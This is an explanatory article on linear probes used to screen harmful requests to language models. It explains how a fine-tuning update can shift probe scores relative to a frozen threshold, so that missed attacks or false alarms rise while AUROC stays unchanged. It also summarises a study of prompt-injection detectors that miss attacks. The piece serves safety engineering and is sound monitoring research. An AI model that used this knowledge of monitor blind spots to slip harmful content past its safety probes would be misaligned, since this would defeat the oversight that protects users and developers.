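# Silent degradation of reused probes: score, calibration and threshold drift after a model is fine-tuned

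## Linear probes, thresholds and model updates

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes its input from inside a neural network. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, turns a prompt into long lists of numbers while producing an answer. A probe uses those numbers to predict something about the prompt, such as whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. The probe scores each prompt and flags any whose score reaches a threshold the developer chose beforehand. AI companies use probes to screen requests because they cost almost nothing to run.

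Developers often fine-tune the underlying models, training them further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and replace old versions with new ones. A probe trained on the old version usually still runs on the new one and often still scores most harmful requests above most harmless ones, but its scores may have shifted relative to the threshold. The probe can then flag many more harmless requests, or miss many more harmful ones, while the most common measure of its quality barely changes.

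### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. After each layer, the model has one list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries.

A model produces a list of activations for each token in a prompt, but a simple probe takes only one list, so whoever builds the probe has to pool them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the activations of the last eight tokens. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) averages over the whole prompt in one part of the study and over the user's message in the other. Here, h(x) denotes the pooled list that a model produces for prompt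 x at the chosen layer.

Training uses prompts labelled harmful or benign. Shire and Kim used 2,000 of each and held back a fifth of them to compare settings, while Tsatsos used 450 in total. The first step is to standardise each of the thousands of coordinates in h(x) by subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation sd, both computed over the training prompts. Some coordinates have far larger values than others, and without this step they would dominate the result because of their size alone.

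Next comes logistic regression, which finds one weight per coordinate (together, the vector w) and a single offset b. The score is

s(x) = w · (h(x) − m)/sd + b

where the division goes coordinate by coordinate and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the products". Take a toy model with only two coordinates. Suppose a prompt has activations 52 and 0.3, the training means are 50 and 0.1, and the standard deviations are 4 and 0.1. The standardised values are 0.5 and 2. With weights of 1.0 and 0.8 and an offset of −1, the score is 0.5 + 1.6 − 1 = 1.1.

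Logistic regression also turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 1.1 becomes 0.75. Training adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Shire and Kim chose the layer by trying every second layer of each model and keeping the one where the probe best separated the two classes on the held-back prompts.

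### Thresholds and error rates

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, T. For logistic regression, the natural choice is a score of zero, where the estimated probability of harm is one half, but this default may not give tolerable error rates. Tsatsos found that at this threshold, probes on four base models flagged between 29% and 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

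The more careful method uses only benign prompts and sets T according to the rate of false alarms the developer will accept. If the limit is 1%, the developer runs 1,000 benign prompts through the model, scores them and puts T at about the tenth-highest score, so that ten of the 1,000 score at or above it. Shire and Kim set their thresholds this way, with 1,000 prompts in one part of the study and 5,000 in the other.

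A threshold that depends on ten scores is a bit noisy even before the model changes. If the 1,000 prompts are a random sample of benign traffic, there is a 95% chance that the true share of benign traffic above the tenth-highest score is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Shire and Kim dealt with this by re-splitting their benign prompts 1,000 times, setting T again on each split and averaging the results.

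Companies set thresholds in much the same way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse or flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. These classifiers were fine-tuned language models rather than probes, but their thresholds work like a probe's.

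Ten invented prompts are enough to define the error rates. Five are harmful, five are benign, and T is 1.0.

| Prompt | Class | Score | Flagged at T = 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 3.5 | yes |
| 2 | harmful | 2.6 | yes |
| 3 | harmful | 1.7 | yes |
| 4 | benign | 1.4 | yes |
| 5 | harmful | 0.8 | no |
| 6 | benign | 0.3 | no |
| 7 | harmful | −0.4 | no |
| 8 | benign | −1.1 | no |
| 9 | benign | −2.2 | no |
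| 10 | benign | −3.0 | no |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that the probe flags. Here it flags one of five (prompt 4, perhaps a question about how to kill a Python process), so the FPR is 20%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, here three of five, or 60%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful prompts that it misses, here 40%. TPR and FNR always sum to 1.

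All of these depend on T. Lowering T to 0 lets the probe catch prompt 5, which raises the TPR to 80%, but the probe then also flags prompt 6, which doubles the FPR to 40%. Raising T to 2 instead removes the false alarms but also a third of the detections. The probe's operating point is the pair of FPR and TPR at the threshold in use.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as T varies over every possible value. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. The table has five harmful and five benign prompts, which make 25 harmful-benign pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in 22 of them. The exceptions are prompt 5, which scores below prompt 4, and prompt 7, which scores below prompts 4 and 6. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88. Random guessing would give 0.5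 and perfect separation 1. Because the calculation doesn't use T, the AUROC is 0.88 whether the threshold is 0, 1 or 2.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a probe can have a good AUROC but only a modest detection rate at the threshold in use. One of Shire and Kim's probes, on the open model Mistral-7B, had an AUROC of 0.917 before any update. With T set for a 1% FPR, it caught about 40% of the harmful prompts. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs. They used a version that covers only FPRs between 0.1% and 10% and spaces them logarithmically, which gives the lower FPRs more weight.

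### Probes as monitors in practice

The main attraction of probes is their low cost. A probe reuses activations that the model it guards has to compute anyway, whereas having a second language model check every request can nearly double a company's computing bill if the checker is as capable as the guarded model.

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons, and tested the probes on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The better linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The study used recorded attacks, and nobody tried to defeat the probes themselves.

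*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed the misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. The best designs are more elaborate than a linear probe. The one selected for closer study takes weighted averages over short windows of text and keeps the highest. Its weighted error on the test data was 2.64%, against 6.18% for a plain linear probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, had a weighted error of 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much.

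Whatever its design, a probe of this kind produces a score and compares it with a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks because they wanted the probe almost never to flag an innocent user. The resulting trade-off between the two kinds of error holds for the scores they used to choose the threshold.

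In the system described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier for the final judgment. The system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The safeguards against cyber misuse in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also use a probe as the first of two stages. Activation probes are also "Layer 0" of the internal monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

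When a probe screens exchanges before a stronger classifier, its false negatives are much more serious than its false positives. A false positive uses some extra computation, but the stronger classifier can still allow the exchange. After a false negative, the exchange never reaches the stronger classifier, so the second stage cannot make up for any drop in the probe's TPR.

### What an update changes and what it leaves alone

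When a team reuses a probe on a new version of the model, it typically keeps the weights w, the offset b, the means m and standard deviations sd, the choice of layer, and the threshold T. A probe carried over unchanged is called a frozen probe. It works only if the new model produces lists of the same length as the old one. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Google's Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 because the lengths differ.

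Among the frozen items, m and sd and the threshold T are easy to overlook. The values of m and sd were measured from the old model's activations on the training prompts, and nothing in the probe corrects them if the new model's activations have a different average or a wider spread. T was likewise set by its position among the old model's benign scores.

An update changes the model's weights, and with them h(x), so the same prompt yields different activations and a different score. Often more than the weights changes. Seven of the 18 numbered updates that Shire and Kim examined also altered the model's configuration, for example the maximum length of text it accepts. The chat format, meaning the markers and standing instructions that software wraps around a user's message before the model receives it, can change as well. Between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta added a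 default block of system text, so the model receives a different input even when the user types the same words. The traffic may also shift around the time of a release for reasons unrelated to the model's internals, as new users arrive with new kinds of request.

The usual reason for reusing a probe, which Tsatsos also gives, is that retraining means collecting labelled prompts, extracting the new model's activations and fitting the probe again for every release. Each of the four base models in Tsatsos's study had at least two successors within months, including a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on reasoning written out by a stronger model.

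This argument is stronger in some settings than in others. A request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it, so a team that kept its labelled prompts can run them through the new model and refit the probe in an afternoon. Refitting is harder for an outside auditor with many models to cover. It is also harder for anyone whose labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether a particular answer was deceptive, because a new model gives new answers. The person running the probe may also have no control over when the model changes. Shire and Kim assume a deployer who did not schedule the new release and has no new labels when it arrives. They make no claim about any deployed system, and there is no evidence here that the probes at Google, Anthropic or OpenAI have failed in this way.

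AUROC, the usual check on a reused probe, depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even if every score changes. Tsatsos applied base-model probes unchanged to the models' successors and found AUROCs close to the originals. Reused probes often pass this check, which is another reason reuse is tempting, but passing doesn't show that the threshold T is still valid. T was set to flag the top 1% of benign prompts on the old model and may flag a different share on the new one.

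## Ranking accuracy, error rates at a threshold and probability calibration

The claim that a probe "still works" after an update can mean that it still tends to score harmful prompts above benign ones, which AUROC measures. It can also mean that the probe's operating point is unchanged, so it flags about the same shares of benign and harmful prompts at T as before. Or it can mean that the probe's probabilities are still calibrated, so that about 70% of the prompts to which it gives a 70% chance of being harmful are harmful. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence for a good result on the other two.

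The word "calibrated" can be confusing because Shire and Kim use it for a probe at its intended operating point, while most of the machine-learning literature uses it for probabilities.

### Why AUROC misses a common shift

Suppose an update changes every prompt's score from s to f(s), where f is strictly increasing, so a higher old score always gives a higher new one. For example, f could add a constant or double the score.

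If the update changes every old score s to f(s), where f is strictly increasing, AUROC stays exactly the same. AUROC depends only on how each harmful prompt's score compares with each benign prompt's score, and f preserves the order of every such pair, including ties.

*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves this for classifiers in general and concludes that AUROC carries no information about probability calibration. The rule must be strictly increasing. Capping all scores at 5, for example, turns some unequal scores into ties and can change AUROC slightly.

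Unlike ranking accuracy, error rates at a fixed threshold can change. After the update, the probe flags a prompt if f(s) ≥ T, which is the same condition as s ≥ f⁻¹(T), where f⁻¹ is the inverse of f. Keeping the threshold at T therefore has the same effect as moving it to f⁻¹(T) on the old model. The developer gets an operating point that was already available on the old model, but that they didn't choose.

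### A worked example

Suppose, for example, that benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and harmful scores follow N(3,1). One percent of N(0,1) lies above 2.326, so a developer who accepts a 1% FPR sets T = 2.326. This threshold is 0.674 below the harmful mean, so 75% of harmful prompts score above it. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The harmful score minus the benign score has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983, where Φ(z) is the share of N(0,1) below z.

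Now let an update move every score by the same amount while T stays at 2.326.

| Change to every score | AUROC | FPR | TPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.983 | 1% | 75% | 25% |
| down by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% | 63% |
| up by 1 | 0.983 | 9% | 95% | 5% |

Out of 10,000 benign prompts, the probe originally flags 100. After the upward shift it flags about 920, and users would probably complain. After the downward shift it flags about four but now misses well over half of the harmful prompts, which monitoring false alarms alone would not reveal. The FPR changes by such large factors because T lies in the thin upper tail of the benign scores, where so few scores exceed T that a modest shift can multiply their number or eliminate most of them.

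Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, ran a similar demonstration on artificial data, with 1,200 examples and a weaker classifier. A large common shift left AUROC at 0.804, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 74% to 55%, close to chance. Varshney also weakened the signal separating the classes without changing the noise. Unlike the common shift, this changed the order of the examples, so AUROC fell, to 0.670 in the worse of two cases. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the shift but only 17% to 37% of that lost to the weaker signal.

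Both demonstrations use invented changes, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Real updates do not shift every score equally, but Shire and Kim found some that moved the operating point a lot while barely changing AUROC.

### What happens to the probabilities

The same example shows how probabilities go wrong. If half of all prompts are harmful, the odds that a prompt with score s is harmful are the ratio of the two bell curves at s:

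e^(−(s−3)²/2) / e^(−s²/2) = e^(3s − 4.5)

The probability of harm is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−(3s − 4.5))). Logistic regression puts its scores on a scale where this becomes 1/(1 + e^(−s)), but the example uses a scale that keeps the benign scores simple. A score of 1.5, halfway between the two means, gives a 50% probability of harm. A probe that reports this probability is perfectly calibrated on the old model.

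After the downward shift, a prompt that scores 1.5 would have scored 2.5 before it. Its odds of being harmful are e³, or about 20 to 1, so the true probability is 95%, but the probe still outputs 50%. After the upward shift, the probe also outputs 50% at a score of 1.5, but the true probability is 5%.

An update can also distort the probabilities without changing any decisions. Suppose it doubles every score's distance from T, so that f(s) = T + 2(s − T). No prompt crosses the threshold or changes rank, so the FPR is still 1%, the TPR 75% and the AUROC 0.983. But a prompt with an even chance of being harmful now gets a reported probability of about 8%.

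Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking either. If 7% of prompts are harmful, a probe that gives every prompt a probability of 7% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026), a benchmark of linear probes on eight models that process images of human tissue, reports a similar case. With only 1% of the training labels for one breast-tissue dataset, the probe on CLIP had the worst AUROC of the eight and, after a standard correction, the best calibration. It assigned 92% of the test images to a single class.

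Several studies have found that probes' rankings carry over to new inputs better than their probabilities do. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), probes trained on English to predict whether a model will solve a problem still ranked problems usefully in other languages, but their probabilities became much less accurate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern for a probe trained on trivia questions and tested on mathematics. Probabilities can be poor even when the inputs do not change. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) describe the raw scores of their probes for wrong medical answers as severely miscalibrated, although the probes ranked answers better than two standard measures of a model's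 uncertainty did. The underlying model stayed the same in all three studies, so they are only indirect evidence about model updates.

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of probability calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the prompts into bins by reported probability, for example 0 to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on. In each bin b, take the average reported probability p_b and the share r_b of prompts that really are harmful. ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of prompts n_b in each bin:

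ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |r_b − p_b|

where N is the total number of prompts. Zero is perfect. Some studies, such as Koyun's on its two-class tasks, use the probability of the positive class in this formula. Others use the classifier's confidence in whichever answer it gives, and compare that with how often the answer is right. The two versions can give different numbers for the same classifier.

In the worked example, ECE is 0 before the update and about 0.16 after a shift of 1 in either direction. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, which discards its sign. A probe that misses 63% of harmful prompts and one that flags 9% of benign prompts therefore have the same ECE.

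ECE can also hide large errors on a rare class. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text such as an email so that a model reading the text will follow them. These detectors are small language models that read the text itself, and Biswas varied the attacks rather than updating a model, but ECE is calculated the same way for a probe. One detector, Meta's 86-million-parameter Prompt-Guard-2, had an ECE of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone, which were scams and misinformation planted in emails and tables. The overall ECE was low because only 60 of the 838 inputs (7%) were attacks, and 7% of 0.907 is about 0.06.

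Biswas derives a general bound from this. If a detector misses m attacks among N inputs and gives each a probability near zero, those misses add at most m/N to the ECE, so ten missed attacks in a million requests add at most 0.00001. ECE is therefore least sensitive to missed attacks when attacks are rare, as they are in most real traffic.

The ECE of 0.907 shows that the attacks received low probabilities, about 9% on average. Biswas treats it as proof of severe miscalibration, but a useless detector that gives every input a probability of 7% would score 0.93 on the attacks alone, even though it is perfectly calibrated when 7% of inputs are attacks. Biswas's detector still caught 78% of these attacks because its threshold was a probability of only 0.004, set to give a 1% FPR on a different set of harmless prompts. At that threshold it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents, and neither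 rate can be worked out from the ECE.

A similar caution applies to Biswas's main finding, that the detectors give the attacks they miss a near-zero probability of being attacks. The finding rests on the average of one minus the reported probability over the missed attacks, which was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to compute it. But missed attacks score below the threshold by definition, and the thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, so this average could not have been lower than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks' scores averaged between 0.001 and 0.007, well under the thresholds in most cases.

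Martin-Maroto and colleagues object to ECE for a different reason. It treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every level of confidence. A classifier with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies, while one with 55% confidence and 50% accuracy makes only one-ninth more. They measure overconfidence by dividing each error by the probability of error implied by the classifier's confidence. They prove that for any dataset of N predictions with at least one wrong, some assignment of confidences makes this measure arbitrarily large while keeping ECE below 1/N, since one wrong answer given with near-total confidence is enough.

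When a probe has a 1% FPR, its false alarms all come from the top 1% of benign scores. An update can raise the FPR to 5% by moving only another 4% of benign prompts above the threshold. The developer then gets five times as many false alarms, but those prompts can change the ECE by only a few hundredths.

### A definition of silent degradation

A frozen probe has silently degraded if its operating point has shifted enough to matter since the developer set the threshold T, but the check in use shows no change.

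How large a shift has to be to matter depends on the harm the errors cause. Shire and Kim count a change in the FPR at the old threshold as material if the rate at least doubles, which they call failing closed, or falls to half or less, which they call failing open. When they study attacks on a probe, they count a drop of ten percentage points in TPR as serious. By these standards, both shifts in the worked example are silent degradation for a developer who checks only AUROC.

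Under the second half of the definition, whether a degradation is silent depends on what a team checks, so the same change can be silent for one team and obvious to another. For example, if only the harmful scores move and their mean falls from 3 to 2.5, the FPR stays at exactly 1%, while the FNR rises from 25% to 43% and AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.961. A team that reacts only to an AUROC drop of 0.05 or more, a limit that Shire and Kim took from an earlier benchmark, would not react to this change. It would react if the harmful mean fell to 2, where the FNR reaches 63% and AUROC drops to 0.921. A team that only counts flagged benign prompts would measure the target FPR of 1% in both cases and miss the degradation.

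Degradation is harder to detect when the update changes the scores of only some harmful prompts. Suppose a tenth of them, perhaps all those about one kind of weapon, score like benign prompts after the update. AUROC falls to 0.935, a drop just within the limit of 0.05, and the overall FNR rises from 25% to 32%, which is within the ten-point limit. Yet the probe now misses 99% of the prompts about that kind of weapon. Measured across all harmful prompts together, this doesn't meet the definition of degradation, so a developer who cares about a particular kind of harm has to measure the TPR for that kind separately.

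The doubling of distances from T falls outside the definition with better reason, because the probe still flags exactly the same prompts as before, even though its probabilities are now wrong. This doesn't affect a developer who uses only the flags, but it is a probability calibration problem for anyone who uses the probabilities, for instance to decide which flagged prompts a human should read first or to combine several probes.

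If only the benign scores fall by 1, the FPR drops to 0.04%, the TPR stays at 75% and AUROC rises. Under the FPR rule, the probe "fails open", which is misleading because it has improved. The change is still worth detecting, since the developer could now lower T and catch more harmful prompts within the same 1% limit.

### When the ranking fails too

In Biswas's experiments, one detector failed mainly because of its threshold, while others failed at ranking. The first was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model prompted to judge whether a text contained an injection. At a threshold set for a 1% FPR, it missed 31% of ordinary injection attempts and 80% of attacks in which instructions hidden in a document hijack the model's task without any harmful wording. On the hidden-instruction attacks, its AUROC was still 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so its scores had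 fallen relative to the threshold, much as in the downward shift. Biswas calls this purely a failure of the operating point, which slightly overstates the case because AUROC had also fallen, from 0.960.

The three purpose-built detectors did worse on the same attacks, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Biswas chose a new threshold for each detector on the harmless documents, again for a 1% FPR, but they still missed at least 96% of the attacks. An AUROC check would easily have revealed this failure, given labelled examples of the new attacks.

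A probe's average confidence can stay high while its ranking collapses, so it can mislead a team that monitors confidence because it has no labels. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression to detect toxic comments from the last-token activations of two Qwen models, scaled to length 1. They used 10,000 public comments, half of them toxic, and kept 2,000 for testing. They simulated updates, without changing either model, by adding random noise to the test activations, shifting them in one fixed direction or rotating them. They then applied the old classifier to the altered activations.

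Before the alterations, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90. At a noise level of 0.028, it was 0.4975, no better than chance. Average confidence (the probability the classifier gave to its own answer) fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues explain that random noise moves scores up and down, which destroys their order, but does not pull them towards zero, where the classifier would report 50%. ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6% according to the study's text, but from 6.1% to 26.9% according to a figure caption.

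Sahoo and colleagues call these confident wrong answers "silent failures", which differ from silent degradation because even a probe that has not degraded makes some confident mistakes. Under the definition above, the collapse is silent for a team that monitors only average confidence, but a team that computes AUROC on labelled prompts would detect it.

There are reasons to doubt how well these results apply to real updates. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1°, but they add it separately to each of 896 coordinates. The total noise is therefore 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6 of the length of the original activation vector, which rotates the vector by about 31°. The result for the fixed direction is also hard to explain. Adding the same small step to every prompt's activations shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, so AUROC should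 hardly change, yet the study reports a fall to around 50% for all three kinds of alteration. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that real updates may cause a different kind of drift.

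## How fine-tuning moves a probe's scores

The worked example used invented shifts. In a real update, the scores move because the activations h(x) change. The probe is linear, so a few lines of algebra show how each kind of change affects the score.

Part of the change in activations is the same for every prompt, and it shifts all the scores by the same amount. The rest differs from prompt to prompt, and it can spread the scores out, squeeze them together or change their order. An update can also make all the activations larger or smaller, which shifts the scores and widens or narrows their spread.

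### A shift common to all prompts

Suppose an update adds the same list of numbers, δ, to every prompt's activations. The frozen probe still divides by the old standard deviations, so in the probe's units the shift is d = δ/sd, coordinate by coordinate. The new score is

s′(x) = w · (h(x) + δ − m)/sd + b = s(x) + w · d

Every score moves by w · d, just as in the worked example, so AUROC cannot show the change.

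The toy model with two coordinates had standard deviations of 4 and 0.1 and weights of 1.0 and 0.8. If an update adds 2 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.1 from the second, d is (0.5, −1) and every score falls by 0.3. If it adds 3.2 to the first coordinate instead, d is (0.8, −1), and w · d is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The activations have moved further, but d is now perpendicular to w, and as Tsatsos points out, movement perpendicular to a probe's weights doesn't change its scores.

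In general, w · d = |w| × |d| × cos θ, where |w| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to w. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, Shire and Kim calculate that the absolute value of cos θ averages about 0.012, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89°. The activations can therefore move a long way with little effect on the scores, while a much smaller movement along w can make the threshold unreliable.

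Fine-tuning produces large shifts in activations that are common to all inputs. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 language models to each of 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. They mostly used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They measured how each input's activations changed and split that change into the average over all inputs and a remainder. The average accounted for 83% of the change (measured by squared length) with LoRA and 81% with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. When LoRA was used to train nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language, the average accounted for 71%.

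The reason is partly geometric. A layer multiplies its input z(x) by a weight matrix, so changing the matrix by ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔW z(x). If z(x) is written as the average input μ plus a deviation, this change is ΔW μ, which is the same for every prompt, plus ΔW times the deviation. If μ is long compared with the deviations, most of the change is usually common to all prompts, so roughly this kind of shift should be expected from any change to the weights, whatever the training was for. Gröger and colleagues support this with a control that used random weights. The cosine between each input's change and the average change was 0.84 in the control, compared with 0.91 for trained LoRA weights on the tasks.

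These figures don't measure how much of the movement in a probe's scores is common. They cover all directions together, and the common share along w alone could be much higher or lower than 83%. Each measurement also used inputs from a single task or behaviour, so the inputs resembled one another more than a chatbot's traffic does. There is some evidence that the shift extends beyond such similar inputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the change in activations after fine-tuning on a narrow topic carries information about that topic even when the model reads unrelated text.

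### A change in the size of the activations

Suppose instead that an update multiplies every prompt's activations by α. Let k be the score the probe would give to activations that are all zero, which is b − w · (m/sd). The part of a score that depends on the activations is then s − k. The update multiplies that part by α and leaves k alone, so

s′ = k + α(s − k) = αs + (1 − α)k

The factor α stretches or compresses the scores, and the term (1 − α)k moves them all up or down. Any positive α keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

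In the running example, benign scores follow N(0,1), harmful scores follow N(3,1) and T = 2.326. If the activations shrink by 20% (α = 0.8) and k = 0, the harmful scores have a mean of 2.4, barely above the threshold, and a standard deviation of 0.8. The FNR rises from 25% to 46%, the FPR falls from 1% to 0.18%, and AUROC stays at 0.983.

The result depends heavily on k. Keeping the threshold T after the update has the same effect as moving it to T + (1 − α)(T − k)/α on the old score scale.

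| Change to the activations | Equivalent threshold on the old scores | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.33 | 1% | 25% |
| α = 0.8, k = 0 | 2.91 | 0.18% | 46% |
| α = 0.8, k = −5 | 4.16 | 0.002% | 88% |
| α = 0.8, k = 5 | 1.66 | 4.9% | 9% |

The same shrinkage makes the probe fail open when k is well below T and fail closed when k is well above it.

The value of k need not be near zero. In the toy model, the first coordinate has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, so zero is 12.5 standard deviations below the mean, and k is −14.3. Shrinking the activations by 5% lowers a score of 1.1 to 0.33. Real language models also have a few coordinates with very large values. A probe that first scales each prompt's activations to length 1, like the toxicity classifier in Sahoo and colleagues' study, is unaffected by such shrinking but is still exposed to common shifts.

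In most current models, the activations can change in size without much change in the model's behaviour. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the usual design, in which each layer takes a normalised copy of the running activations as input and adds its output to the originals. Normalising removes the overall size, so the layer's output is nearly the same whether the activations are large or small. A probe that reads the activations before normalisation is still affected by their size, so if α changed, the probe's scores could move while the model's answers stayed much the same.

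Few published measurements show whether α does change. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports activation lengths for a reward model, a language model that scores answers. On harmful items, the average length was 146.42 before a control fine-tune and 145.64 after it, a fall of about 0.5%. But these measurements come from the final layer, and probes usually read middle layers. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and finds that tuning mainly changed the peaks in late layers. However, it measures the largest single coordinate, which can change with little effect on the overall length.

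*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that normalisation keeps lengths within a narrow range, and finds that they vary only slightly more in an instruction-tuned model than in its base version. This is variation between prompts within one model, but α depends only on the difference between the two models' average lengths. Those averages can differ even when each model's lengths are tightly clustered. The 20% shrinkage in the example is an illustration, and the little direct evidence available suggests a smaller change.

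### The two-moment model

A common shift and a change of size both turn the old score s into a new score of the form αs + c. Shire and Kim tested whether a rule of this form accounts for what happens to benign scores in real updates. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. Their two-moment model replaces each old benign score s with

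μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach T. The order and the shape of the old distribution stay the same, and only its centre and width change. If the model gives the right FPR, a change in the centre and width is enough to account for the damage. If it doesn't, something else has happened, for instance a small group of benign prompts jumping over the threshold while the rest stay put.

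They fitted the model to 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They recorded predictions for nine further updates at seven layers each (63 cases) before computing any of the evaluation scores. The predicted change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of the 63 cases (90.5%).

A rule that always predicts no change would have scored 0.65 on the same measure, because the FPR changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in 41 of the 63 cases. In the 22 cases where it changed by at least that much, the model was close enough in 17 (0.773). This is still a respectable result for two numbers per case, but it leaves almost a quarter of the important cases unexplained.

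A simpler version of the model that shifts the benign scores but ignores the change in their spread did much worse. Its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 in 73.0% of all 63 cases, not far above the no-change rule, and in only 40.9% of the 22 that moved. In an earlier test, Shire and Kim had also wrongly predicted that moving the old benign scores by the measured shift along the probe's direction would give the right change in FPR.

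Spread matters so much because a 1% threshold lies far out in the tail. In the running example, if the benign standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2 and the mean stays at 0, the FPR rises from 1% to 2.6%. Larger activations could cause this, as could the part of the change that differs between prompts. If the update adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score, the benign scores spread out by about 12%, the FPR rises from 1% to 1.9%, and AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.971. The two-moment model would fit the benign scores just as well here, so a good fit does not show that the update preserved the ranking or that the activations changed size.

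The shift still seems to cause most of the error. When Shire and Kim corrected the frozen probe's means m for the new model and left sd alone, they got 76% of the improvement that came from correcting both, averaged over seven updates. In five of those updates, the improvement was too uncertain to divide between the two corrections. But getting the FPR right to within a factor of 1.5 usually requires correcting sd as well.

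The score model explains the change in FPR but does not forecast it, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from running the fine-tuned model on the same benign prompts used to measure that FPR. Anyone who has run those prompts can count the flags directly. A check for developers based on the same two quantities uses separate prompts. The score model also leaves out harmful scores, so it does not give a TPR.

The shift plays a larger role in *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (2026), an anonymous conference submission on a different kind of probe, which predicts when a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) will make a mistake. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the paper finds that post-training mostly shifts the scores by a constant amount, so the rankings survive but the probabilities drift out of calibration. The two results are compatible because a small change in spread can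 greatly affect the top 1% of benign scores while barely changing the average error in the probabilities.

The submission also shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update. For example, if the average score of a probe that predicts mistakes falls after an update, the scores may have drifted down, or the new model may make fewer mistakes. The scores could look the same in both cases, so labels are needed to tell which one occurred.

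### A controlled experiment with LoRA

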